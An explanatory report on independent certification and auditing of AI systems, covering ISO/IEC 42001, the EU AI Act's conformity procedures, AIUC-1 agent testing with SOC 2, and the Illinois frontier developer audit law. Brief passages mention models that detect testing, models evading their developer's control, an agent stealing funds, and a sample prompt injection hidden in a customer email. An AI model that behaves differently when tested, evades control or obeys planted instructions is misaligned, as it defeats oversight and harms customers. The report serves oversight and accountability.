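# Independent certification of AI systems: what an outside certifier can verify, and why a sound report may not constrain the developer

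## What independent certification is and who takes part

In independent certification, an outside body, the certifier, examines a product, service or organisation against written criteria and signs a certificate stating its conclusion. The criteria may come from a technical standard, a law or a company's own published policy. The certificate records that a specific thing met specific criteria at a specific time. Consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains already have examiners of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems, which people now rely on daily, face less rigorous outside scrutiny than these do.

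In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The six companies behind a voluntary White House accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). But Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found no standard for what a rigorous audit entails.

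Independent certification raises two questions that people tend to conflate. The first is what an outsider can establish about an AI system or the company that runs it, and the second is what happens as a result. A certifier can reach a correct and well-supported conclusion without the developer changing anything. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, Bogen (2025) observes that nearly all the goals people set for such work presume that the findings will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risks, but that people's ideas of how this will happen differ widely.

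### First, second and third parties

Certification is a type of conformity assessment, which is any procedure that shows whether something meets its requirements. Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, maintain the common vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies assessments by who carries them out and what stake that party holds.

In a first-party assessment, a provider assesses its own product or an organisation assesses itself. An AI company that tests its new model before release and publishes the results is doing a first-party assessment. So is a consultant whom the company controls, or an investor who examines a product they have invested in. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a consumer association or a city council that tries out an assistant before buying it. Regulators who enforce consumer-protection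 law are also second parties, because they represent users. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

A certifier paid by the developer is still a third party as long as the developer does not control it, because ISO/IEC cautions against confusing these labels with the parties to a contract. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. A firm with its own owners and offices may be independent in that sense and still lean towards a pass because it needs next year's fee.

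Bogen asks, more practically, whether the developer decides which systems the examiner sees, what the examiner may ask, and whether anyone else reads the answers. By these criteria, much third-party work on AI is only moderately independent. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information.

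### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Writers on AI use these words loosely. Bogen found people treating auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as interchangeable. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024), a paper on what auditors need to see, describes audits as "structured evaluations". This loose usage can do harm because a company that has paid for one activity can easily let the public believe it has passed another.

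Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that operates it, though in this field the word most often means tests on a model. For example, a tester might send a model a thousand requests for help with a crime and count 970 refusals. The result of an evaluation is a number or a description. Judging whether 970 refusals are enough also requires a threshold, which Bogen advises evaluators to set before they run the test.

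An audit checks claims against evidence. The auditor gathers information and judges how far a system or organisation meets requirements that have already been stated. The evidence may include test results, logs, training records and interviews. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor of a frontier developer to use non-public information both to verify the company's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against outside standards.

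ISO/IEC also distinguishes between verifying and validating a claim, which is important for AI. Verifying a claim means confirming that it is true of events or results that already exist, while validating it means confirming that it is plausible for an intended future use. An auditor can verify that a filter blocked 98 per cent of a set of attacks in March, but can at most confirm that it is plausible the same filter will keep pupils safe in next year's classrooms.

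In certification, a third party reviews evidence about whether something meets a set of criteria and, if the evidence shows that it does, issues a statement saying so. When a company issues such a statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by a panel from universities, companies and non-profits, adds that the certifier's statement is typically a mark or label.

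An audit can be complete even if its conclusion is unfavourable, but certifiers issue certificates only for favourable conclusions. An outsider who counts certificates therefore doesn't see the applications that failed. ISO/IEC notes that a certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own; legal force has to come from a statute or a contract. Much of the writing on frontier AI uses "auditor" where standards specialists would use "certifier", but an auditor who signs a conclusion that a company has met stated criteria is doing a certifier's work.

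Accreditation is one level above certification. The accreditor examines the certifier rather than the AI system, and attests that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. The Certification Working Group lists the national accreditation board in the United States, the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service as examples. An accredited certifier can still be wrong about a particular model, and accreditation for one job, such as checking how companies manage information security, does not cover another, such as testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Accreditation for frontier AI was still little developed in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended that the field set up an accreditation programme for its auditors and that policymakers create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that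 oversees the auditors of public companies.

### Model, system and company

Suppose a city housing office offers tenants an assistant that answers questions about rent and repairs. The office rents the underlying model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text, from a frontier developer. A contractor has built a system around the model: standing instructions, a tool that looks up a tenant's file, a filter that catches risky answers, and a clerk who reads anything about eviction before it goes out. The developer is a company with staff, computers, security rules and some way of deciding when a model is safe to release.

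A certifier can examine any one of these without the others. It might attest that a given version of the model refuses to help with cyberattacks under stated conditions, that the assistant makes fewer than two errors in a hundred answers on tenancy rules, or that the developer logs its incidents and has given a named officer the power to stop a release. These facts are largely independent. A developer can keep perfect incident logs while its model is easy to misuse, and an assistant built on a sound model can still give tenants wrong answers because its look-up tool fetches the wrong file.

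Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They worry most about readers who treat a good test result for a model as a verdict on its developer. Thieves can steal a model that tested well, and a company can do harm with a model that it uses only internally.

The Certification Working Group reports that people often mistake a management-system certificate, which covers how an organisation runs its affairs, for a product certificate, though certifiers issue the two under different procedures. A buyer who makes this mistake believes that the product works, when the certificate shows only that the seller has a process for handling risk. The group wants rules for joint certification of management systems and products. It reasons that generative AI products contain large unknowns, which makes evidence about how the company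 manages risk more valuable, but that the risks of a particular use still require an examination of the product itself.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. The housing office's certifier can read the assistant's answers for a month and still not know how the developer will change the underlying model the following week.

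### What each party wants from a certificate

The developer hopes mainly that certification will win customers. Brundage and colleagues note that an outside examination can catch a fault before it becomes a costly incident, reassure government agencies and firms that hesitate to buy, and set the product apart in a tender. A careful developer has another reason to seek certification, because without outside checks a careless rival can make the same safety claims while spending less. Some developers may also want protection from lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, a non-profit, has been seeking state laws that would give companies some legal immunity if they prove, through voluntary testing by outside panels, that they follow safety standards.

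The deployer, meaning the company or agency that puts a system to use, wants someone else to test what it lacks the skill to test itself. It also wants evidence it can show a court. The law has not yet settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying frontier AI, and a credible audit lets the deployer document its caution before anything goes wrong. Insurers and investors have similar interests. Some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because they lack the data to price them. Many frontier developers are also deployers, since they sell finished products built on their own models.

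Certifiers depend on fees and reputation. According to the Certification Working Group, they invest in methods and training only when they expect enough demand to earn a return. Accreditors want certificates from different firms to mean the same thing. ISO/IEC recognises that the owner of a certification scheme, who maintains its rules, may also be a certifier. Such a body has a commercial interest in criteria that its clients can meet.

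A regulator wants to know whether companies obey the law, but rarely has the specialists to find out alone. Brundage and colleagues favour a division of labour in which private auditors examine companies while governments help to set the standards and punish violations. The Certification Working Group thinks this leaves the government with the hardest part, because somebody with democratic authority has to decide what certification is for. Without that decision, certifiers will not know what to look for and buyers will be unable to compare certificates. The regulator also needs legible findings, meaning findings that an outsider can read, compare and act on.

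The affected public includes many people who never chose the system, such as tenants, job applicants, and victims of fraud committed with a model's help. They have no contract with the certifier and may see only a shortened version of its report. Bogen writes that developers probably see assessment as a voluntary way to manage business risk, while public-interest advocates want it to show the wider effects and help regulators enforce the law. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned in September 2026 that a badly designed regime could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' practices much.

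These interests all align while a system is sound, but they diverge when the finding is bad or the certifier has missed something. Legal immunity helps a developer most after an accident, when the injured most need the courts. Brundage and colleagues think that even then, audit evidence could fairly be used to clear a company that behaved responsibly. Whether it would clear only such companies depends on how much the certifier could find out.

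### The steps of an engagement

One certifier's examination of one client runs roughly in this order:

1. The parties fix the criteria and the scope: which system, version, uses, risks and period the examination covers.
2. The client chooses a certifier, or someone else chooses for it, and they settle the fee, any conflicts of interest and the right to publish.
3. The developer grants access, which covers what the certifier may query, read and run, and whom it may interview. Access limits assurance, the degree of confidence that the evidence can give a reader, for which Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four levels.
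4. The certifier confirms that the system it is examining is the one that people actually use.
5. The certifier tests the system's behaviour and judges how much a clean result is worth, given that some models can tell when they are being tested.
6. The certifier checks the developer's records, and the developer's argument that the risk is low.
7. The certifier reviews the evidence, reaches a decision and writes a report that a regulator or a buyer can use.
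8. After issuing a certificate, the certifier repeats some of the work at intervals, and suspends or withdraws the certificate if the system no longer meets the criteria.

An error early in the sequence undermines the later steps. If the certifier tests the wrong version, its tests may be carried out correctly and still describe a system that nobody uses. Even when the certifier makes no mistakes, the developer does not have to act on the result unless a law, a contract or the threat of losing customers forces it to.

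The repeat work, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance, matters more for AI than for a product that stays the same after it leaves the factory. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under the current ISO/IEC vocabulary, a client may also ask the certifier to withdraw its certificate, so a certificate's removal from a register does not by itself show that the system failed.

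## Deciding what is certified and against which criteria

The first decision in any certification is whether to certify a management system, a product or a control environment. A control environment is the set of safeguards around a service, such as approvals for software changes and alerts when something breaks.

A company can hold all of these at once. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit and advisory firms, announced in May that it had obtained a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI and a SOC 2 Type 2 report on its controls. The examiners looked at different things and gathered different evidence, though a customer who sees three badges on one website may think they all confirm the same thing.

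### ISO/IEC 42001: how an organisation manages AI

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. To conform, an organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and decide what to do about those risks. It must also monitor the results, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and testing. The organisation may leave out a control if it explains why in a document called the statement of applicability.

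The certifier works in two stages. It first reads the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. It then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. A certificate normally runs for three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in July 2025 and sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds AI-specific requirements, such as what the audit team must know. These requirements still concern audits of organisations rather than of technical systems. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues, all at the German Accreditation Body, note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that a certifier accredited only to ISO/IEC 17021-1 lacks the competence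 to assess technical systems.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore records the auditors' finding that the organisation's way of managing AI, within a stated scope, met the standard at the time of the audit. It gives no error rate for any product and does not show which risks the organisation decided to accept.

Suppose the contractor that built the city housing office's assistant applies for certification. The standard requires it to set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The contractor decides to accept up to ten wrong answers in a hundred, since a clerk checks the riskiest answers, and a director signs the decision. In use, the assistant gets eight answers in a hundred wrong. The contractor measures this every month, discusses it at a quarterly review, and draws up a plan, with a name and a date on it, to repair the faulty look-up tool. The auditor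 finds that the risk assessment, approved limit, measurements and repair plan all conform to the standard. If tenants ask 5,000 questions a month, the assistant gives 400 wrong answers while the certificate remains valid.

An auditor could object if the contractor had never considered how a wrong answer about rent arrears would affect a tenant, or if it had exceeded its own error limit and done nothing. But the standard sets no error rate against which the auditor could judge the contractor's limit of ten per cent. A buyer who required an error rate below two per cent would reject the same assistant.

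A narrow scope can lead to the same result. If the contractor applies for a certificate that covers only the office where it builds scheduling software for clinics, the auditor has no reason to open the housing assistant's log. The certificate will state that scope, but the contractor's advertisements may omit it.

### The EU AI Act: whether a high-risk product meets the law

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as a product. Its strictest product requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, those built into certain regulated products or intended for certain sensitive uses. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets out two procedures for showing this.

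Under Annex VI, known as internal control, the provider assesses its own system. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the sign that a product may be sold in the EU. This is a first-party assessment, and it produces no certificate.

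Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body, which is a certifier that a member state has authorised for this work, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards. It may ask for further evidence or tests, and must run tests itself if the provider's own do not satisfy it. If the system passes, it issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for the sensitive uses and up to five for regulated products. The CE mark looks the same under either procedure, except that the notified body's identification number follows it when one took part.

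Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses. Jacobs and colleagues explain that biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, are the only ones on the list that can require a notified body. Even their providers may choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to support EU law, or common specifications adopted by the Commission. Systems for the other listed uses, including education, hiring and law enforcement, go through internal control. An employer who buys a tool for ranking job applicants will therefore see a CE mark based on the vendor's own assessment. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the notified-body route to these other uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

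AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, follows the procedure in the relevant law. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures and found that many examine the product without auditing the organisation behind it. They consider examining the product alone inconclusive for AI. A system may keep learning after the inspection or behave in ways nobody could have predicted from it, so a great deal depends on how the company responds to unexpected behaviour.

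The Commission's proposal to amend the Act would have added an audit of the organisation but removed the technical checks. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products could then pass on the audit alone. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, keeps the technical checks and also requires the assessment to cover the quality management system.

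Manufacturers can still avoid a notified body in two ways. First, some product laws let them assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. They can still do so if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI requirements. Second, AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment, and the law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from one. AI in an exempt device is therefore not subject to the high-risk requirements, however dangerous a malfunction would be. Jacobs and colleagues call this gap a failure of legislative design.

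**When the requirements apply.** The 2026 regulation also postponed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III (sixteen months later than planned) and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (a year later). The European Union said it postponed them mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the system were not ready in time.

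If a provider put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements do not apply to it until the provider significantly changes the design. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies for years without any assessment. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

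Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to finish, and that the published standards will create a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows them counts as meeting the corresponding requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The content of the standards therefore matters a great deal, because the Act itself requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no figure. The CE mark doesn't show how often a tool goes wrong, so a buyer who wants to know should start with the instructions for use, where the provider has to declare the system's accuracy.

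**Who may act as a notified body.** Only designation under the Act makes a certifier a notified body. DEKRA, a testing and certification company, has begun to prepare by obtaining accreditation for biometric AI systems from the Dutch Accreditation Council. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* overstates this accreditation by calling it the first official authorisation to carry out assessments under the Act.

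A notified body's designation also limits the kinds of system it may assess. The 2026 regulation introduced a list of codes for these kinds, with separate codes for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agents. A body with expertise in image recognition may therefore have no authority to assess a system built on a language model. Certifiers that already assess products such as medical devices may examine the AI in them for now if they meet certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. When a developer builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office takes responsibility for any third-party assessment and assigns the work to a notified body.

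### AIUC-1 and SOC 2: testing agents and checking controls

An AI agent is a system that acts through other software. It might issue a refund or change a customer's booking as well as answer questions. AIUC-1 is a private standard for agents, owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Schellman, a US audit firm and the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says AIUC offers certification, auditing and insurance for agents.

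An AIUC-1 examination includes a review of a company's safeguards and direct tests of its agents. Fieldguide reports that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and that testers repeat their work at least every quarter. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in a customer's email that tells the agent to send out another customer's address. The certifier then sees what the agent does, which an auditor couldn't learn from reading only the company's test policy.

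Companies describe the certificate differently. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* presents it as evidence that an organisation takes AI governance seriously and has introduced and tested risk controls. Fieldguide's co-founder Chris Szymansky described agents with "traceability, human oversight, and guardrails in the core of how they work", and said that AIUC-1 certifies this. The announcement also says the certificate shows that the agents operate safely. CompliancePoint's description is easier to defend. Testers choose adversarial scenarios because they are likely to break an agent, so if an agent fails 20 out of 2,000, its one per cent failure rate applies only to those scenarios. Its failure rate with ordinary customers could be far lower, or higher if they often ask for something the testers did not think of.

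AIUC-1 also differs from the ISO and EU schemes in who owns the criteria. AIUC accredits the auditors who examine companies against its standard, whereas national accreditation bodies oversee certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Certified companies may also help shape the standard. When KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its AI systems, it announced that it would also join the consortium of security leaders who contribute to AIUC-1. Such members know how agents fail in practice, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own agents can pass.

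A SOC 2 examination covers the controls around a service. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, maintains its criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is always in scope, and the client chooses which others to include. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* calls it an "assertion-based examination". The client's management describes its system and asserts that the controls are suitable, and an independent accountant gathers evidence and gives an opinion on that assertion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months or a year.

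A SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's report, though companies often advertise it as "SOC 2 certification". The accountant's opinion can be unfavourable, and a careful customer will read the exceptions listed in the report. The report need not cover how a model behaves. For example, an accountant may confirm that two people approved every change to an agent's permissions in the past year without testing the agent itself. KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the criteria to cover AI.

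The AICPA and AIUC have announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027. The pairing is attractive because the accountant can establish that a company restricted who could change its refund agent throughout the year, while the AIUC-1 tester tries to talk the agent into paying a refund that it should refuse. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing a promising step and highlights the quarterly retesting, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments. Desai also warns that when major risks fall outside an evaluator's scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. The pairing doesn't remove that danger, since a company might submit its customer-service agent for testing and leave out a newer agent that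 handles payroll. The quarterly tests would then not check whether employees will be paid correctly.

### The three schemes compared

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AIUC-1 with SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object** | An organisation's management of AI | An AI system, with the provider's quality management system | An AI agent, with the controls around the service |
| **Criteria** | International standard; the organisation sets its own risk limits | Legal requirements, with European standards to supply the detail | AIUC's standard for agents and the AICPA's criteria for controls |
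| **Tests of behaviour** | The organisation's own, which the certifier checks through records | The provider's own; under Annex VII, the notified body may demand or run more | Adversarial scenarios under AIUC-1; SOC 2 requires no tests of the model |
| **Validity** | Three years, with surveillance at least yearly | Under Annex VII, up to four years for Annex III uses and five for products; under Annex VI, no certificate | AIUC-1 tests at least quarterly; a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a past period |
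| **Main readers** | Buyers and business partners | Regulators and buyers | Corporate customers and their security staff |

A certificate under one scheme can make another easier to obtain. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, says that companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 have a head start on AIUC-1 because some controls overlap, especially in governance and data security. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that an agent would resist an attack, and it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the EU lists that standard in its Official Journal for that purpose.

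### Process criteria and outcome criteria

All three schemes rely partly on process criteria, which require an organisation to do certain things, such as test each release or name someone who can stop a launch. Outcome criteria concern how the system performs once people use it, such as whether it gives fewer than two wrong answers in a hundred.

The main argument for process criteria is that they outlast a single version of a model. A developer may replace its model several times during the three years of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A rule that every version must pass a test before release applies to all of them, while an error rate measured on the first version is weak evidence about the fourth. Process criteria also cover failures that nobody foresaw. A certifier cannot list every way an assistant might mislead a tenant, but it can check whether somebody reads the complaints and has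 the authority to act on them.

This argument works only if someone keeps checking. Jacobs and colleagues regard continuous surveillance as essential because it becomes clear only over time whether an organisation follows its own procedures. Under Annex VII, the notified body carries out surveillance of the quality system. Annex VI has no equivalent, so most of the high-risk uses in Annex III depend on the provider checking its own quality system once.

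A deeper weakness of process criteria, which the housing contractor illustrates, is that an organisation can follow a sound procedure and still reach a bad decision, and the auditor of the procedure may have no grounds for objecting. Procedures also leave much the same paper trail whether or not they change anything. If a risk committee met twelve times last year and approved every release, its minutes may look alike whether or not the members studied the test results. An auditor can interview the members and ask for an example of a release they delayed, but a company with good products may have had no reason to delay one.

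Outcome criteria avoid this by measuring what users encounter. A tenant who asks an AI assistant when the rent is due cares whether the answer is right, not how the assistant was approved. Outcome figures also let a buyer compare two products that have passed the same test. A small company with a good product can meet an outcome criterion without hiring a compliance department, as long as it can afford the tests.

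But outcomes are hard to measure well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and says it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. A company that knows the test can also improve its score without improving the product much. If the certifier always draws on the same 500 tenancy questions, the contractor can make sure the assistant answers those correctly.

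Averages can hide serious failures as well. Suppose one question in twenty comes from a tenant who writes in Polish, and the assistant gets 20 per cent of those questions wrong but only 1 per cent of the rest. Its overall error rate is 1.95 per cent, so it meets the criterion of fewer than 2 per cent, even though tenants who write in Polish get wrong answers twenty times as often as everyone else. The certifier could set a separate limit for each language, but only if someone had thought of language as a risk when the parties wrote the criteria.

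Jacobs and colleagues conclude that an assessment has to cover both the AI system and the organisation behind it. A draft European standard, prEN 18285, takes this approach. VDE, a German technical association, says the standard will give notified bodies a common structure for assessing a provider's technical documentation and the maturity of its quality management system.

The housing office could do something similar on a smaller scale. Its criteria might set a limit of two errors in a hundred for each main language and require the contractor to measure every new version and withdraw any that exceeds the limit. The certifier could then test the error rate and audit the contractor's routine, and the contractor could no longer choose its own limit. Such criteria cost more to check, because few people are good at both testing software and auditing an organisation. For Annex VII, the European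 association of accreditation bodies already prefers certifiers that meet ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products, because the procedure involves more than an audit of a quality system.

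## Audits of frontier developers: what the new rules require

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certification is voluntary, and the EU AI Act's strictest assessments depend on a system's intended use. Several US measures adopted in 2026 concern outside audits of AI developers, including those that train the most capable models. The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo such audits, while the White House accord relies on voluntary promises. California will regulate AI auditors but does not require companies to hire them.

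### Which companies and risks the Illinois Act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The company is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenues of $200 million that trains such a model must publish some basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but doesn't need an auditor. The Act doesn't cover the contractor behind the housing office's assistant because it has never trained a model on that scale.

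An outsider can check revenue and computing power fairly easily, but neither measures danger. A company that finds a way to train with less computing power could build an equally capable model below the threshold. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes a related objection from California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024. He objected that the bill based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone would deploy the model in a high-risk setting. This objection has less force against the Illinois Act, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it for tutoring.

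The Act deals only with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
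- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an agent built on a frontier model, acting alone, steals $40 million from a bank's customers. The loss is far below the Act's $1 billion threshold, so a developer could leave thefts of that size out of its risk assessments without breaching the Act. The Act also does not cover biased hiring decisions or wrong advice to tenants. Passing the Illinois audit is therefore not evidence that a developer has addressed any of these harms.

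### When the audits start and what they examine

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. From 1 January 2028, large developers must also have a "frontier AI framework" in force, a published set of procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. An auditor who arrives that month will therefore find few records of compliance with the framework requirement. Developers that already follow such a policy can show earlier records, but the Act doesn't specify the period that an audit must cover.

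The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and the deadline for publication runs only from when the developer receives the report. A company that hired an auditor in January 2028 and received the report fourteen months later could argue that it had met both requirements. The state could reply that the Act also penalises a failure to have the audit performed, but a fixed delivery date would have avoided the dispute.

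The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act. A large developer must write, publish and follow its framework, and review it at least once a year. Whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

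Other important duties fall outside the required audit because they are not in section 10. Section 15 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, within 72 hours. Section 20 protects employees who report dangers. A developer could miss the 72-hour deadline and still receive a clean audit report, unless it had promised in its framework to meet that deadline. This gap is odd because the Act allows developers to substitute an equivalent federal regime only if that regime's audits cover incident reporting.

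### The auditor and its access

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring specialists, even if the lead auditor had never tested a model. The Act requires no licence, accreditation or state approval. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Krywko found that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of frontier AI.

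The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that also sells consulting services to the developer would have one.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. If a developer has blacked out a test result in a public risk summary, the auditor is entitled to see it. "Materials" clearly covers documents and records, but the Act does not mention interviewing staff or sending questions to the model. An auditor who wants to do either will have to argue that the right to materials extends that far.

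Developers may also impose security rules to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. They may require the auditor to read documents on the premises, and may restrict taking notes, copying documents and removing papers. There is good reason for these limits, since a stolen description of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. But an auditor who cannot keep notes may be unable to defend a disputed finding a year later, and nobody else can repeat the work from the auditor's files. The Act does not require the developer to choose the least restrictive rule that would protect the secret.

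### What the report contains and who sees it

The auditor's report must include:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation and rationale for each, and any recommendations for improving compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out these duties and given them enough power;
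4. the people involved in the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
6. the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Unlike a certificate, the audit report is due whether or not its conclusion is favourable, so outsiders will be able to see that a developer failed, unless the relevant passages are redacted.

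Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send a redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. These officials may ask for access to the report, but the Act again provides it "with redactions".

No clause of the Act requires developers to give the two offices an unredacted audit report. Section 15 may suggest otherwise, because it exempts from public-records requests any unredacted report "in the possession of" those offices. The exemption protects a full report that reaches officials in some other way, for example because a developer volunteers it. Illinois does require developers to keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the document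 will exist if a court orders its release.

The developer, not the auditor, makes the redactions. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Suppose the auditor writes that a filter failed to block 60 of 200 requests for help with a pathogen, and the developer blacks out both numbers and the pathogen's name. The name may well be dangerous to publish and the numbers probably aren't, but an official who sees only black bars and the words "public safety" has little basis for disputing the decision. The Act gives the auditor no right to object to a redaction or to tell officials that it hides an unfavourable finding.

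### "Substantially complied" with what?

The auditor's main conclusion depends heavily on a framework that the developer writes. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the Act sets no thresholds and requires no particular safeguards. The developer must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but may choose which ones.

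The housing contractor had the same freedom under ISO/IEC 42001 when it set its own limit for wrong answers. A frontier developer could decide that a model needs extra safeguards only if it can guide a complete novice through every step of making a biological weapon. An auditor who considered this threshold much too high would have no obvious ground in section 10 for finding non-compliance if the developer had published it, tested its models against it and acted on the results. The Act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a threshold could satisfy that definition while being far too lax. A threshold that no model could ever reach would probably not satisfy it, because it would do none of these things.

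A developer with a strict framework can get a worse audit report than one with a lax framework. Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will each spend four weeks attacking every new model before release, but releases one model after the second team has had only three weeks. Another developer promises outside testing "where appropriate", decides that none is appropriate and does none all year. The first developer's auditor may have to report a material deviation, while the second's has nothing to report on this point. A reader who compares only the auditors' conclusions will wrongly think the second developer is more careful.

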